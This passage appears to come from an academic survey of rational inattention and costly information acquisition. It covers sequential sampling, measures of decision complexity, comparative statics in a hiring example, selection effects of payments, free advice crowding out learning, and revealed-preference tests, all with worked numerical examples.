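This is Pomatto and colleagues' formula for constant marginal cost. An employer who interviews until she is sure enough therefore makes the same choices as one who buys a one-off test at the price the formula gives, with c/ρ as the unit cost. When the prior is not at even odds, the formula's coefficients change with it, because the expected duration is an average over good and bad applicants. Stephen Morris and Philipp Strack established the equivalence in 2019, and Gonçalves notes that it extends to problems with more than two states. A modeller who cares only about choices can use the one-off version, which is usually simpler, and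 use the sampling version when there are data on time.

Gonçalves uses the same link to show that decision time also rises and then falls with complexity outside Wald's problem. He takes any cost of information that meets some mild conditions, lets complexity scale it up, and assumes that people take longer when the total cost of the information they gather is higher. That total is zero when information is free and close to zero when it is prohibitively expensive, so it must peak in between. In the Shannon model, the employer with a prior of 0.5 incurs a total cost of 1.31 if λ is 2, 1.64 at 5, 1.11 at 10 and 0.61 at 20. The total cost could in principle have several peaks, but with two states and symmetric payoffs it has only one if uncertainty is measured by entropy or variance.

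### When nobody knows how hard the problem is

In Wald's problem, the employer does not know whether the applicant is good, but she knows how fast the evidence will come. Her quick and slow answers to the same problem are therefore equally accurate, because each rests on the same final amount of evidence. Experiments, however, usually find that slow answers are less accurate.

In *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling*, Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2015) model a person who is unsure how much the options differ. If she has compared two products for a long time and the evidence still barely favours either, she infers that they are about equally good. More thought could then gain her little, so she settles for weaker evidence. The amount of evidence she needs before choosing falls toward zero, eventually in proportion to 1/t, where t is the time spent. Late answers therefore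 rest on less evidence than early ones and are more often wrong.

They also prove a more general result about evidence that drifts at a constant rate and fluctuates at random. Slower decisions are less accurate if the threshold for deciding falls over time, more accurate if it rises, and equally accurate if it stays constant. When an experimenter instead interrupts people at arbitrary moments, those with more time do better, so slower decisions can be less accurate even though more time improves accuracy.

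A weakness of this approach is that optimal stopping alone predicts almost nothing. Fudenberg and colleagues show that a threshold of any shape can be optimal if the cost of time varies in the right way from moment to moment. The prediction that quick choices are better depends on their assumption that this cost is constant, which is plausible for a short experiment but less so for someone with a deadline.

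Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2022), in *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions*, studied high-stakes decisions in professional chess, using more than 80,000 moves from about 1,600 tournament games. They left out each player's first 15 moves, which professionals mostly know by heart, and rated the rest with a chess program far stronger than any human. Players took longer when they had more alternatives to consider and when the best move was only slightly better than the second best. They moved faster when they had little time left on the clock. After allowing for these factors, a player's faster moves were better than the same player's slower ones.

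The link between slower moves and worse ones fits the model with unknown differences. A player may find a position hard in ways that the program's measures miss, and then move both slowly and badly, so the link does not show that thinking longer makes a move worse. Gonçalves's result is also compatible with harder positions taking longer, because grandmasters may seldom meet a position in which further thought is hopeless, or may not recognise one until they have thought about it.

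Unknown difficulty also affects which ideas people pursue. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models a problem solver who can pay to come up with a new approach or put more effort into an existing one. Each approach is either valid or flawed. A valid one leads to success at a random moment, sooner on average if the problem is easy. When an approach has not worked, the solver can't tell whether it is flawed or the problem is hard.

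Suppose a solver faces a problem that is equally likely to be easy or hard, and each approach to it is valid with probability 0.5. A valid approach succeeds at a rate of 1 per month if the problem is easy and 0.1 if it is hard. After two months without success on one approach, the solver thinks it valid with probability 0.32. She tries a second approach for two months and fails again. The problem now seems more likely to be hard, which makes the first failure weaker evidence against the first approach, so the probability that the first approach is valid rises to 0.36. Wu proves that the best strategy alternates between trying new approaches and returning to abandoned ones, and that the solver should put more and more effort into existing approaches before adding another. She would never return to an abandoned approach if she knew how hard the problem was.

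### Thinking about facts already in hand

A chess player can see the whole board and still not know the best move, just as someone who has read every pension brochure may not know which plan to choose. Standard decision theory treats people as if they already knew everything that follows from the information they have.

Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass drop this assumption. In their framework a person chooses an algorithm, and her payoff depends on both the action it recommends and the computation it does. *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014) gives the example of a safe. Learning the first 20 digits of its combination seems to be worth nothing by the usual measure, but it has value when computation counts against her payoff.

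The same idea may explain why people stick with what they have. In *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (2011), Halpern and Pass consider employees who can enrol in one of several plans. Someone who is fairly happy with her current plan may reasonably decide that comparing the others is not worth the effort, while a new employee has to choose a plan and is more likely to compare them. If just starting the comparison takes more effort when there are more plans, a longer list can discourage people from comparing any.

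These models assume that people weigh the cost of thinking against its benefit. *Cost-benefit analysis in reasoning* (Alaoui and Penta, 2018; final version published in 2022) asks what conditions a person's decisions to stop thinking must meet to fit this assumption, and finds that they are weak. The central condition is that thinking serves only to improve the choice, so a person would not think about a decision if her payoff would be the same whatever she did. The cost of a further step of thinking must also be independent of the stakes, so that raising them increases the value of thinking but not its cost.

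Two familiar kinds of behaviour break these rules. People who choke under pressure reason worse when the stakes are higher, as if the stakes had raised their cost of thinking. People who are averse to thinking may turn down a step of reasoning even if it takes no effort and could improve their choice. In either case, an observer who inferred a person's cost of thinking from her behaviour at low stakes would mispredict her behaviour at high stakes.

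The basic conditions do not determine how people value another step of thinking. Alaoui and Penta add further conditions that lead to particular formulas, two of which give very different answers in the hiring example. Suppose the employer's prior is 0.7, so she intends to hire, and one more round of thought would reveal whether the applicant is good. Under the *value of information* formula, the round is worth her average gain from it, which is 3. Under the *maximum gain* formula, it is worth the most she could gain by changing her mind, which is the 10 she saves by not hiring a bad applicant. If the round costs 4, she skips it under the first formula and goes ahead under the second.

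A person who judges each step separately may also stop too early. If no single step can change her mind but two together could, she never takes the first. Alaoui and Penta (2021) extend the value-of-information version to someone who anticipates her later steps and evaluates them as a consistent Bayesian would.

Comparisons between people and AI systems show why the thinker's goal matters. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) points out that a person who fails quickly may have judged that more work was not worth it. An AI reasoning model, which generates intermediate text before answering, may continue long after further text has stopped improving the answer if its training favoured features of longer responses. The length of its reasoning is then a poor guide to the difficulty of the question. To measure what extra computation achieves, the paper proposes randomly assigning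 different length limits to repeated runs of the same model on the same question.

### Measuring the complexity of a decision

The evidence speed ρ describes how hard a problem is without explaining it. Gabaix and Graeber (2024), in *The Complexity of Economic Decisions*, try to derive complexity from a decision's parts. They compare thinking to production in a factory, with mental effort as the input. If L is the effort and C the complexity of the decision, then the quality of the decision, as a share of the possible gain over not thinking, is

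Q = (L/C)^(1−γ),

up to a maximum of 1. The parameter γ, here between 0 and 1, determines how quickly the returns to effort diminish. With γ = 0.75, a decision that takes 100 units of effort to get exactly right takes only about 25 to get 71% right. Economic decisions rarely need perfect answers, so this seems a more useful starting point than the effort needed for perfection.

Suppose the best action depends on several components. Component i has its own complexity c_i and accounts for a share s_i of the variation in the best action. If the person divides her effort among the components as well as she can, the complexity of the whole decision is

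C = (Σ s_i^(1/γ) c_i^(1−1/γ))^(−γ/(1−γ)).

For example, a manager's best price may depend on five costs, each with a complexity of 1. If all five matter equally, C is 5. If one accounts for 80% of the variation and the others for 5% each, C falls to about 1.84 because she can concentrate on the important one. With one unit of effort, her decision is 67% right when the costs matter equally and 86% right when one matters most.

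The formula also explains why some economic news is harder to act on. A household that learns of a permanent rise in income can spend the extra amount each year without calculation. If it receives a one-off payment, it has to consider how many years to spread the money over. If the interest rate changes, it has to consider both the number of years and its willingness to postpone spending, so Gabaix and Graeber count this as twice as complex as the one-off payment.

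In Gabaix and Graeber's experiment, 194 people divided a budget between two food vouchers, one valid in the coming week and one six months later. The budget, the interest rate and the number of times interest compounded varied across 81 versions of the task, and each person did five. Participants then compared pairs of versions and judged which made it harder to get close to their own best answer. Gabaix and Graeber converted these judgements into difficulty scores, using two mental arithmetic sums to fix the scale.

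Predicted complexity accounted for 79% of the variation in the average scores. In versions that the formula rated as more complex, people made larger errors and responded less to changes in the best answer. When the ideal amount for the first voucher rose by $1, the average choice rose by about 95 cents in the simpler half of the versions and 79 cents in the more complex half. The link with time was positive but weak, accounting for only 9% of the variation. This is roughly what one would expect from Gonçalves's result, even though none of the tasks was hopelessly hard.

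The high figure of 79% needs some care because it describes averages over only a dozen or so people for each version, and the versions with no interest and equal budgets were bound to score low, since they hardly require any thought. The formula also depends on how the modeller splits up the decision. A shopper who sees a price and a tax separately has two components, while one who sees only the total has one. Gabaix and Graeber accept that choosing the split takes judgement in each application.

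A single number may not be enough to rank tasks by complexity. Bronnikov and Tsakas (2025), in *A robust measure of complexity*, call one task more complex than another only if people are less likely to solve it whatever the reward. Under this definition, some pairs of tasks cannot be ranked. Suppose task A has two equally likely answers and a unit cost of information of 5, while task B has two answers, one with a prior probability of 0.7, and a unit cost of 10. In the Shannon model, a reward of 2 makes people right 60% of the time in A and 70% in B, where they just guess the more likely answer. With a reward of 20, they are right 98% of the time in A and 88% in B.

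People may also enjoy being right, and an observer can't see how much. If this satisfaction is worth 10 on top of any reward, people do better in A at every reward, so B now counts as more complex. But the gap narrows, for example from about 10 percentage points to less than 5 at a reward of 20. Bronnikov and Tsakas prove in general that stronger inner motivation makes more tasks comparable but makes the differences between them less clear. They also warn that effort doesn't necessarily rise with complexity, in line with Gonçalves.

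### Is choosing information well too hard?

All these models assume that someone who finds thinking effortful chooses as if they had solved a difficult problem. Maćkowiak and colleagues answered this objection by saying that the theory describes practised choices. Recent work in computer science strengthens the objection but also gives their answer some support.

Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, studies only the last step, in which a person has received a signal and has to act on it. The person knows the process that generated the signal but has to work out the signal's probabilities. For instance, an employer may know every rule in a screening program and still have to work out how likely its verdict is for good and bad applicants. Liu proves, under a standard assumption in computer science, that unless one action is best in every state, no efficient method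 finds the best action for every such process and signal. A method is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem's description.

The proof constructs a signal that leaves the person's belief just above or just below the point at which she should change her action. Which side it falls on depends on whether more than half of all possible inputs make a certain logical formula true, so anyone who could always choose the right action could also determine whether more than half do. With 100 yes-or-no inputs there are about 10^30 combinations, and experts believe that no shortcut to counting them always works. The proof needs only two different signals, so the difficulty does not come from the number of signals.

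Accepting a nearly optimal action doesn't help if the guarantee must hold after every signal, because an action with a better guarantee than a fixed action chosen without looking at the signal still can't be computed in a reasonable time. The problem becomes manageable if the person only wants to do well on average and with high probability, and if the number of possible signals is limited. She can then simulate the signal process many times for each state, count how often each signal appears, and choose the best action based on these frequencies. The number of simulations needed grows in proportion to the number of possible signals.

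Simulation resembles experience, which gives some support to the defence of the theory based on practice. A manager who has seen how hundreds of hires turned out can learn what a type of CV is worth without analysing how applicants write their CVs. But a simulation covers every state, whereas the manager never finds out how the applicants she rejected would have performed. Practice is therefore a better defence of the theory where people see the results of all their choices.

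Liu stresses that the results concern the worst case. Many real signals have a structure that makes them easy to interpret, and the theorem does not show how common the hard ones are. The theorem also applies more directly to reports that other people have designed than to the Shannon model, where each signal simply recommends an action and the hard part is choosing the information.

One response is to include the cost of planning in the model. Halpern and Pass treat thinking about which algorithm to use as one more option that the person can choose or abandon. The modeller must still assume that the person handles some level of the problem well, because otherwise each decision about how to decide adds another cost, without end. In their review *A Timeline of Cognitive Costs in Decision Making*, Schulze, Aka and colleagues (2025) note that research has largely overlooked the cost of choosing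 a strategy. They add that some people never start on a problem, such as claiming a tax exemption, because it looks too daunting.

Schulze and colleagues also describe how repetition turns strategies into routines and habits that take less effort. This supports applying the theory to familiar decisions, but it complicates one of the theory's main uses, predicting how people's attention responds when payoffs change. A routine learned under the old payoffs may persist for a while under the new ones. The predictions should therefore fit best after people have had time to adjust, and they may not hold in a test that changes the rewards from one question to the next.

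## Deriving predictions about choices and payoffs

A modeller derives a prediction by changing one feature of a decision problem and working out how the decision maker responds. A decision maker with full information knows the state and always takes the best action. If her information is fixed, her signals stay the same, and the modeller only has to check whether the change alters her best action after each signal. If she chooses her information, she may want different signals, so the modeller has to solve the whole problem again.

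The table compares the three cases for the employer with λ = 10 and a prior of 0.5. Each cell shows the share of good applicants she hires, followed by the share of bad applicants she hires. Under fixed information, she keeps the test she would choose at the outset in the Shannon model, which is right 73.1% of the time.

| Change | Full information | Fixed information | Chosen information |
|---|---|---|---|
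| None | 100%, 0% | 73%, 27% | 73%, 27% |
| All payoffs double | 100%, 0% | 73%, 27% | 88%, 12% |
| Prior rises to 0.6 | 100%, 0% | 73%, 27% | 87%, 48% |
| Prior rises to 0.7 | 100%, 0% | 73%, 27% | 97%, 84% |
| Subsidy of 2 for each hire | 100%, 0% | 73%, 27% | 88%, 50% |
| Subsidy of 5 for each hire | 100%, 0% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| A second, identical contract to offer | 100%, 0% | 73%, 27% | 73%, 27% |

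### Higher stakes and different priors

As before, only the employer who chooses her information reacts when the payoffs double. The direction of this effect does not depend on the particular cost function, provided that the cost does not rise with the stakes, but the size does. Her new accuracy ranges from 80% to 96% across the four costs compared earlier, and it would stay at 73% if her capacity for information were fixed.

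With more than two states, it is harder to predict even whether a person will learn more or less. *The comparative statics of persuasion* (2022) shows that with two states, she learns more when information becomes cheaper or more valuable, but suggests that such results will be hard to obtain with more states. Higher stakes may lead her to learn more about one distinction and less about another, so that neither the old nor the new information structure is more informative in Blackwell's sense. Whitmeyer's weaker conclusion, that she has no reason to switch to a strictly less informative structure, still holds for any cost subtracted from the payoff.

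When the employer chooses her information, a higher prior makes her more likely to hire good and bad applicants alike. With λ = 10, the logit rule adds a bonus to hiring of 9.3 at a prior of 0.6 and 26.3 at 0.7, which Maćkowiak and colleagues call an attention-driven bias. With the fixed test, her chance of hiring each type of applicant is the same at all these priors, but she hires everyone once her prior passes 0.731. A gradual change in how often she hires equally good applicants therefore points to chosen information, at least if her fixed information is a pass-or-fail test. The stricter prediction that her two posteriors do not change with her prior also requires a posterior-separable cost with the same measure of uncertainty at every prior.

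When information is fixed, an employer can also hire fewer applicants even though the applicants have improved. Suppose an applicant may be hopeless (worth −10), ordinary (worth −1) or outstanding (worth 10), with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. A fixed test reveals only whether the applicant is ordinary. The employer hires the 70% who are not ordinary, since they are worth 1.4 on average. Now suppose the probability that an applicant is hopeless falls to 0.1 and the probability that an applicant is ordinary rises to 0.5. Applicants are better, yet she hires only 50% of them, because more are ordinary.

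Matějka and McKay prove that this cannot happen in the Shannon model. If a person comes to believe that an action is more likely to yield a payoff above any given cutoff, she takes it at least as often as before. With λ = 10, an employer who chooses her information hires 60% of applicants before the change and all of them afterwards.

### A hiring subsidy

Suppose the government pays the employer 2 for each person she hires. Hiring a good applicant is now worth 12 to her and hiring a bad one −8. With full information, she still hires only good applicants. With the fixed test, hiring someone who failed was worth −4.62 before the subsidy, so even with the extra 2 she still rejects anyone who fails.

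If she chooses her information, the method from the solved example gives her new posteriors. Let h be her belief that an applicant is good when she hires, and r her belief when she rejects. The conditions are

h/r = exp(1.2) and (1 − h)/(1 − r) = exp(−0.8),

with the solution h = 0.637 and r = 0.192. Without the subsidy they were 0.731 and 0.269. She needs less confidence to hire because a bad hire costs her less, and more confidence to reject because she would forgo more by turning away a good applicant. For the two beliefs to average 0.5, she has to hire 69% of applicants instead of 50%. The share of good applicants she hires rises from 73% to 88%, and the share of bad ones from 27% to 50%.

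Her gross payoff before the subsidy falls from 2.31 to 1.90, because the additional bad hires outweigh the additional good ones. Her net payoff, including the subsidy, rises from 1.20 to 2.39, because she receives an average of 1.38 per applicant from the government and spends 0.89 on information instead of 1.11. Someone who judged the policy by the quality of her decisions would conclude that it did harm, even though she is better off.

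| Subsidy | Good applicants hired | Bad applicants hired | Gross payoff before subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 27% | 2.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 50% | 1.90 |
| 4 | 99% | 90% | 0.41 |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

She stops looking at applicants altogether once the subsidy reaches 4.34.

*Attentional Complements* divides the effect of a higher payoff into two parts. The action becomes more attractive for any given attention, and the person also changes what she attends to. The logit rule can be used to divide the subsidy's effect in a similar way. If the employer's overall probability of hiring stayed at 0.5 in the formula, the subsidy would raise the share of good applicants she hires to 77% and the share of bad ones to 31%. The rest of the increase, to 88% and 50%, comes from the change in the overall probability. A modeller who fitted an ordinary logit to her choices before the subsidy, and then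 added 2 to the payoff from hiring, would therefore miss most of her response.

The exact figures assume the Shannon cost, but they are not very sensitive to that assumption. If the cost is instead based on the variance of beliefs, and scaled to give 73.1% accuracy without a subsidy, the employer hires 90% of good applicants and 53% of bad ones when the subsidy is 2. The prediction that both posteriors fall as the subsidy rises holds for posterior-separable costs in general.

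A response to a subsidy does not prove that someone chose her information. If the fixed test gave a score from 0 to 100, the employer would lower her pass mark when a subsidy made hiring more attractive, and she would hire more applicants of both kinds. Telling the two explanations apart requires a prediction that does not generally hold when information is fixed.

When a person can choose her information flexibly, raising an action's payoff also never makes her worse off. Matějka and McKay contrast this with a model by Weibull, Mattsson and Voorneveld, in which a person controls the precision of her signals but not their form. In that model, higher payoffs can make some states harder to recognise and so lower her expected payoff.

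### Who accepts when the payment rises

People who find learning hard respond more to payments. In the hiring example, an employer with λ = 5 and one with λ = 10 both hire half of their applicants at first. With a subsidy of 2, the first hires 58% and the second 69%, so the second employer's share of all hires rises from 50% to 55%. The first employer still identifies most applicants correctly, so her decisions depend mainly on whether each applicant is good. The second knows less about each applicant, so the subsidy affects her decisions more.

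Ambuehl, Ockenfels and Stewart (2022), in *Who Opts In?*, study people who can accept or refuse a payment to take part in something with uncertain consequences, such as a medical trial or a new job. They prove for the Shannon cost that, as the payment rises, the group that accepts contains more people with a high cost of information, as long as nobody accepts without learning anything. Simulations gave the same result for several other costs. People with higher costs also decide on weaker evidence, so they are more likely to regret accepting. Making the consequences harder for everyone to understand increases the difference in how people respond. If people instead have fixed information of varying quality and cannot choose what to learn, a higher payment does not always attract the less informed.

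In their experiment, 584 students in Cologne decided whether to accept gambles. A participant received €2, €6 or €10 for accepting, and then lost either nothing (a good gamble) or €12 (a bad one), with equal probability. Before deciding, she could study a list of sums with answers, such as 23 + 45 = 68. In the medium version, 35 of the 60 answers were correct if the gamble was good and 25 if it was bad. Learning was easier with lists of 25 sums, where 15 or 10 answers were correct, and harder with lists of 100, where 55 or 45 were correct. There was no time limit, so participants could choose how many sums to check and could look harder for one kind of evidence than for the other. They spent a median of 74 seconds on a list.

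With the short list, raising the payment from €2 to €10 increased acceptance from 40% to just under 55%. With the long list, it rose from 15% to over 60%. People who accepted after seeing a short list won about 90% of the time, compared with 60 to 80% after a long one, depending on the payment. A higher payment made winning less likely among those who accepted, as the theory predicts.

Ambuehl and colleagues also measured how reluctant each participant was to check sums by asking how much money they would want for checking more. With the long list, the more reluctant half of the participants made up 37% of those who accepted €2 and 53% of those who accepted €10. The pattern was similar for mathematical background. As the payment rose from nothing to €12, the estimated share of science and engineering students among those who accepted fell by 9 percentage points. There was no such pattern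 for honours courses in German, which should not help anyone check sums. Scores on a reasoning test did fall among those who accepted as the payment rose, but only in the group that was not paid for good results on the test.

A control condition gave participants fixed information instead of letting them choose it. They saw a list of 60 sums with all but 20 blurred, and the computer told them how many of those 20 were correct. If reluctant people accepted higher payments more readily for some other reason, such as a taste for risk, the effect should have remained, but it disappeared. The two conditions differed significantly in how strongly reluctant people responded to payment, but not in who accepted (p = 0.15).

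Participants noticed that long lists and high payments made their decisions less reliable, but underestimated by how much. This matters for rules on informed consent, under which people should understand what they agree to. Raising the payment for a medical trial may bring in more volunteers who understand it poorly, and each volunteer may investigate the risks less carefully. Ambuehl, Ockenfels and Stewart's earlier version, *Attention and Selection Effects* (2018), also applies the theory to prices. It predicts that customers will respond more strongly to price when quality is harder to judge, unless the price is so extreme that nobody inspects the product.

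### Adding a copy of an existing option

A commuter takes the train half the time and a red bus half the time. A blue bus is then added that is identical except for its colour. The ordinary logit model predicts that she will now take each of the three a third of the time, so adding a duplicate bus reduces her train journeys. Gérard Debreu used a similar example to criticise the logit model in 1960. In the Shannon model, she still takes the train half the time, and if she divides her bus journeys equally, she takes each bus a quarter of the time.

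The same applies to the second contract in the first table. If the employer can hire on either of two identical contracts, the share of good applicants she hires rises from 73% to 84% in the ordinary logit, and the share of bad ones rises from 27% to 42%. In the Shannon model, the two contracts split the overall probability of hiring, and the shares of good and bad applicants hired don't change.

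This prediction doesn't depend on the person choosing her information or on a particular cost function. A duplicate leaves the best available payoff unchanged at every belief, so it gives her no reason to learn anything different or to act differently on what she learns. But she must know beforehand that the two options are equivalent. If she thinks the blue bus may be faster on some days, adding it gives her a new option.

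### Adding an option that makes an old one more popular

A new option can also lead a person to choose an existing option she had ignored. Suppose the employer's prior is 0.2 and λ is 10. She rejects everyone without looking, because good applicants are too rare to justify the effort of finding them. The agency that sends the applicants now offers compensation for unsuitable ones. If she makes a claim, her payoff is 10 when the applicant is bad and, because of a penalty, −20 when the applicant is good.

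Claiming without looking would earn her 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. But a mistaken claim loses her so much that she now does better by examining applicants first, and when she finds one who is probably good, she hires them instead of claiming. In the Shannon solution, she hires 82% of good applicants and 3% of bad ones, and makes a claim for everyone else. Her hiring rate rises from zero to 19%, although the payoffs from hiring have not changed.

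With fixed information, a new option can never make an old one more popular, because after any given signal she either switches to the new option or keeps her previous choice. Matějka and McKay note that the effect is also impossible in any random utility model, where people's tastes vary at random and each person picks her favourite option. The effect therefore requires information that responds to the options on offer. It does not require the Shannon cost, which only determines how large the compensation has to be. Experimenters have since looked for the effect in the laboratory. *How to Make an Action Attractive* (2024) credits Müller-Itten and colleagues with a full account of when new actions activate old ones.

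Other new actions discourage learning. For example, the internal candidate, with a certain payoff of 10, made every test of the applicant worthless. Whitmeyer's condition for a single new action separates the two cases. All information remains at least as valuable as before if the new action is best only at beliefs where the same existing action was the only best choice. The compensation claim meets this condition because it replaces only rejection, when she is fairly sure that the applicant is bad. The internal candidate does not, because that option replaces hiring as well as rejection.

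Whitmeyer also finds that removing actions cannot make all information more valuable, unless the removed actions or the remaining ones were never worth taking in the original problem. A regulator who bans a product to make customers think harder may therefore succeed with some customers, but cannot be sure of succeeding for every prior and every kind of information.

### Free advice before learning

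Free information that arrives before a person starts learning both informs her and changes what she goes on to find out for herself. In the hiring example, suppose the employer sees the result of a free test that is right 60% of the time. Her belief moves from 0.5 to 0.6 or 0.4. Both lie between her usual posteriors of 0.731 and 0.269, so she continues learning until she reaches one of these. Her decisions are therefore as good as before, and her gross payoff is still 2.31. The cost of her own information falls from 1.11 to 0.91, which raises her net payoff by 0.20, exactly what the free test would have cost her.

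A free test that is right 80% of the time moves her belief to 0.8 or 0.2, where she stops learning. Her gross payoff rises to 3 and her information cost falls to zero.

Chen and colleagues prove that if there are two states and the cost is posterior-separable with the same measure of uncertainty at every prior, free advice never lowers the expected gross payoff, whatever the actions and payoffs. The hiring example shows why. The employer's gross payoff is zero for priors up to 0.269, then rises with a slope of 10 up to 0.731, and then with a slope of 20. Advice spreads her beliefs out around the prior. Because the slope never falls as the prior rises, the average of the payoffs at the new beliefs is at least as high as the payoff at the prior.

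With three states, advice can make decisions worse. In Chen and colleagues' example, a doctor decides whether to treat a patient who may have a low-risk condition, a severe condition, or a condition for which treatment is harmful. Not treating has a payoff of 0 in every state, and λ is 1.

| Condition | Prior probability | Payoff from treating | Treated without advice | Treated with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
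| Low-risk | 0.3 | 1 | 44% | 0% |
| Treatment harmful | 0.6 | −3 | 1.4% | 0% |
| Severe | 0.1 | 3 | 86% | 100% |

Without advice, the doctor examines patients before deciding. Her gross payoff is 0.364, the examinations cost 0.244, and her net payoff is 0.120. A free AI system then identifies every severe case without error. When it flags a patient, she treats at once. When it doesn't, the patient is low-risk with probability 1/3 and would be harmed by treatment with probability 2/3. Low-risk patients gain only 1 from treatment, so examining patients to find them is no longer worthwhile, and she sends home everyone without a flag. Her gross and net payoffs are now both 0.1 × 3 = 0.3.

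Her gross payoff has fallen by 17.6%, although the advice contains no mistakes and she responds to it optimally. Better treatment of severe cases adds 0.043 and avoiding harmful treatment adds 0.026, but neglecting low-risk patients loses 0.133. Before the advice, she examined patients partly because she might find a severe case, and those examinations also picked up low-risk cases. She stopped examining patients once the system had found the severe cases.

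This result requires that the doctor choose what information to gather. If she had to carry out the same examination with or without the flag, the flag could only add to what she knew, so her expected gross payoff could not fall. If she already had full information, the flag would make no difference.

Whether the advice did harm depends on whose payoff counts. The doctor gains 0.18 because she saves the whole cost of examinations. Her patients bear the consequences of her decisions but none of that cost, so the gross payoff is closer to what matters to them. A hospital that records only outcomes would see a decline, but one that also values its doctors' time might still want the system.

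Chen and colleagues examine how common the problem is when the task is to classify cases and information has a Shannon cost. Advice never lowers the gross payoff if all categories are equally important or if there are only three, but it can if there are four of unequal importance. In their example, correctly identifying a case is worth 30 in each of three urgent categories and 5 in a routine one. Advice that a case is probably routine shifts attention from telling the urgent categories apart to identifying the routine one. The gross payoff falls by only 0.6%, from 4.594 to 4.567.

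They also show that whenever some advice lowers the gross payoff, there is a series of increasingly informative signals along which the payoff first falls and then rises. Perfect advice always leads to the best decisions, so a developer who gradually improves a system may see results worsen before they improve. Making advice easier to interpret can also lower the gross payoff, because people then rely on it more and investigate less.

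### When free information can lower the net payoff

A person who chooses optimally never loses from free information, net of her own information costs, if the price of each test doesn't depend on her beliefs. She could ignore the information and do what she did before. Chen and colleagues prove that free advice also never lowers the expected net payoff in the Shannon model. If the advice lowers her gross payoff there, she saves at least as much in information costs.

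With other costs that depend on beliefs, the argument can fail, because advice may raise the cost of the doctor's old test. Chen and colleagues give an example with the same treatment payoffs, but with different priors and advice and a cost based on squared probabilities. The advice lowers the gross payoff from 1.113 to 0.863 and the net payoff from 0.629 to 0.496, so the doctor would prefer never to have received it. Ignoring the advice would not help, because in this model the cost of a test depends on what she believes when she runs it. This seems a stronger argument against applying such a cost to purchased tests, whose fees do not depend on the buyer's beliefs, than against free advice.

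### Free information that arrives later

The timing of free information also matters. *Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition?* (Aycinena, Elbittar and colleagues, 2023) studies people who know that free signals will arrive after they have decided how many to buy. The theory predicts that this promise reduces purchases only if a person is undecided, so that a single signal would determine her choice. If she already leans one way, one weak signal is worthless alone, but combined with the free signals still to come it may change her choice, so the promise can give her a reason to buy.

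In the experiment, participants guessed whether a jar was red or blue, each with probability 0.5. The jar held 100 balls, 60 of its own colour and 40 of the other. Everyone saw four free draws and could buy up to five more at a price that varied by round. A correct guess earned 1,000 experimental dollars and a wrong one 300, minus the cost of any draws bought. Some participants saw all four free draws before buying, others saw two before and two after, and others saw all four after.

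The main comparison is between two situations in which the probability that the jar is red is the same, 9/13 or about 0.69. In the first, a participant has seen three red draws and one blue, and no free draws remain, so bought draws can change her guess only if she buys at least three. In the second, she has seen two red draws and no blue, and two more free draws are coming, so even one bought draw could matter.

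Aycinena and colleagues ran the experiment with 72 students in Guatemala and 84 in California. In comparisons between different people, 53.5% bought at least one draw if more free draws were coming, against 34.5% if none were. In comparisons of the same people under different timings, the figures were 40.8% and 31.3%. The number of draws bought showed a similar pattern, but the evidence was weaker. Among participants whose free draws so far left the two colours equally likely, the promise of more free draws reduced purchases, again as predicted. Participants rarely had trouble using the draws, and guessed the colour they had seen more often in about 95% of cases.

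The additional purchases did not make guesses more accurate. The theory also predicts this, because people who have seen all their free draws can decide whether more evidence is worth buying, while those still waiting have to buy without knowing whether they will need it. Participants generally bought more draws than the theory predicted, and their measured risk aversion could not explain the excess.

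These results and the treatment example both depend on people adjusting what they learn, but they rely on different assumptions about what information is available. The doctor can choose any examination, while the participants can buy only whole draws of fixed quality, so a small purchase may be worthless on its own. If the participants could buy any information structure, even a small amount of well-chosen information would have some value, and they would no longer have this reason to buy more after being promised free information.

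## Testing whether people choose information as the theory says

An experimenter can't see what people learn before they act, or how much effort it takes them. But if she sets the problem, she knows the true state each time and can record the action they take. Economists call these records *state-dependent choice data*. In the hiring example, the data might show that the employer hired 73% of good applicants and 27% of bad ones.

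*Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition* (Caplin and Dean, 2014; journal version 2015) gives two conditions for judging whether a record of choices fits the theory when only the decision maker knows what information costs. An experimenter who knows the prior and the payoffs can check both conditions without assuming a mutual information cost or any other cost function.

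### Acting well on what one has learned

The data show how likely each state was when a person took a given action. Caplin and Dean call this probability the *revealed posterior*. For example, if this employer's prior is 0.5, 73% of the people she hires are good. The condition of *no improving action switches* requires every action to be the best choice given its revealed posterior.

Suppose instead that the prior is 0.7 and she hires 60% of good applicants and 40% of bad ones. Out of 100 applicants, she rejects 28 good ones and 18 bad ones, so 61% of those she rejects are good. She earns 3 per applicant, but would earn 4 by hiring everyone. No cost of information can explain this, because she could hire the people she now rejects without learning anything more.

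She may have rejected some people with more confidence than others. The revealed posterior is then the average of her actual beliefs. If rejecting was best at each of those beliefs, it is also best at their average, so the condition must hold whatever signals she used.

Take two states in which a correct choice earns the same reward. Let μ be the prior probability of state 1, and let a and b be the correct actions in states 1 and 2. The condition is then

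μP(a|1) ≥ (1 − μ)P(a|2) and (1 − μ)P(b|2) ≥ μP(b|1).

If the two states are equally likely beforehand, both parts reduce to P(a|1) ≥ P(a|2), so the person only has to choose a at least as often when it is right as when it is wrong.

### Using the best information where it is worth most

The condition of *no improving attention cycles* compares several decision problems. Caplin and Dean give an example with two equally likely states, where wrong choices pay nothing. In the first problem, action a pays 10 in state 1 and action b pays 20 in state 2. In the second, a pays the same, but the alternative pays only 10 in state 2. A person chooses correctly two thirds of the time in the first problem and three quarters of the time in the second.

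Her gross payoffs in the two problems are 10 and 7.5, a total of 17.5. If she swapped the information she uses in them, her payoffs would be 11.25 and 6.67, a total of 17.92, so she is using her better information in the problem where it is worth less.

No cost function can explain these choices. In the problem with the larger prize, she didn't use the better information, although it would have earned her an extra 1.25, so it must cost at least 1.25 more than the information she used. In the other problem, she did use it and earned an extra 0.83, so it can cost at most 0.83 more.

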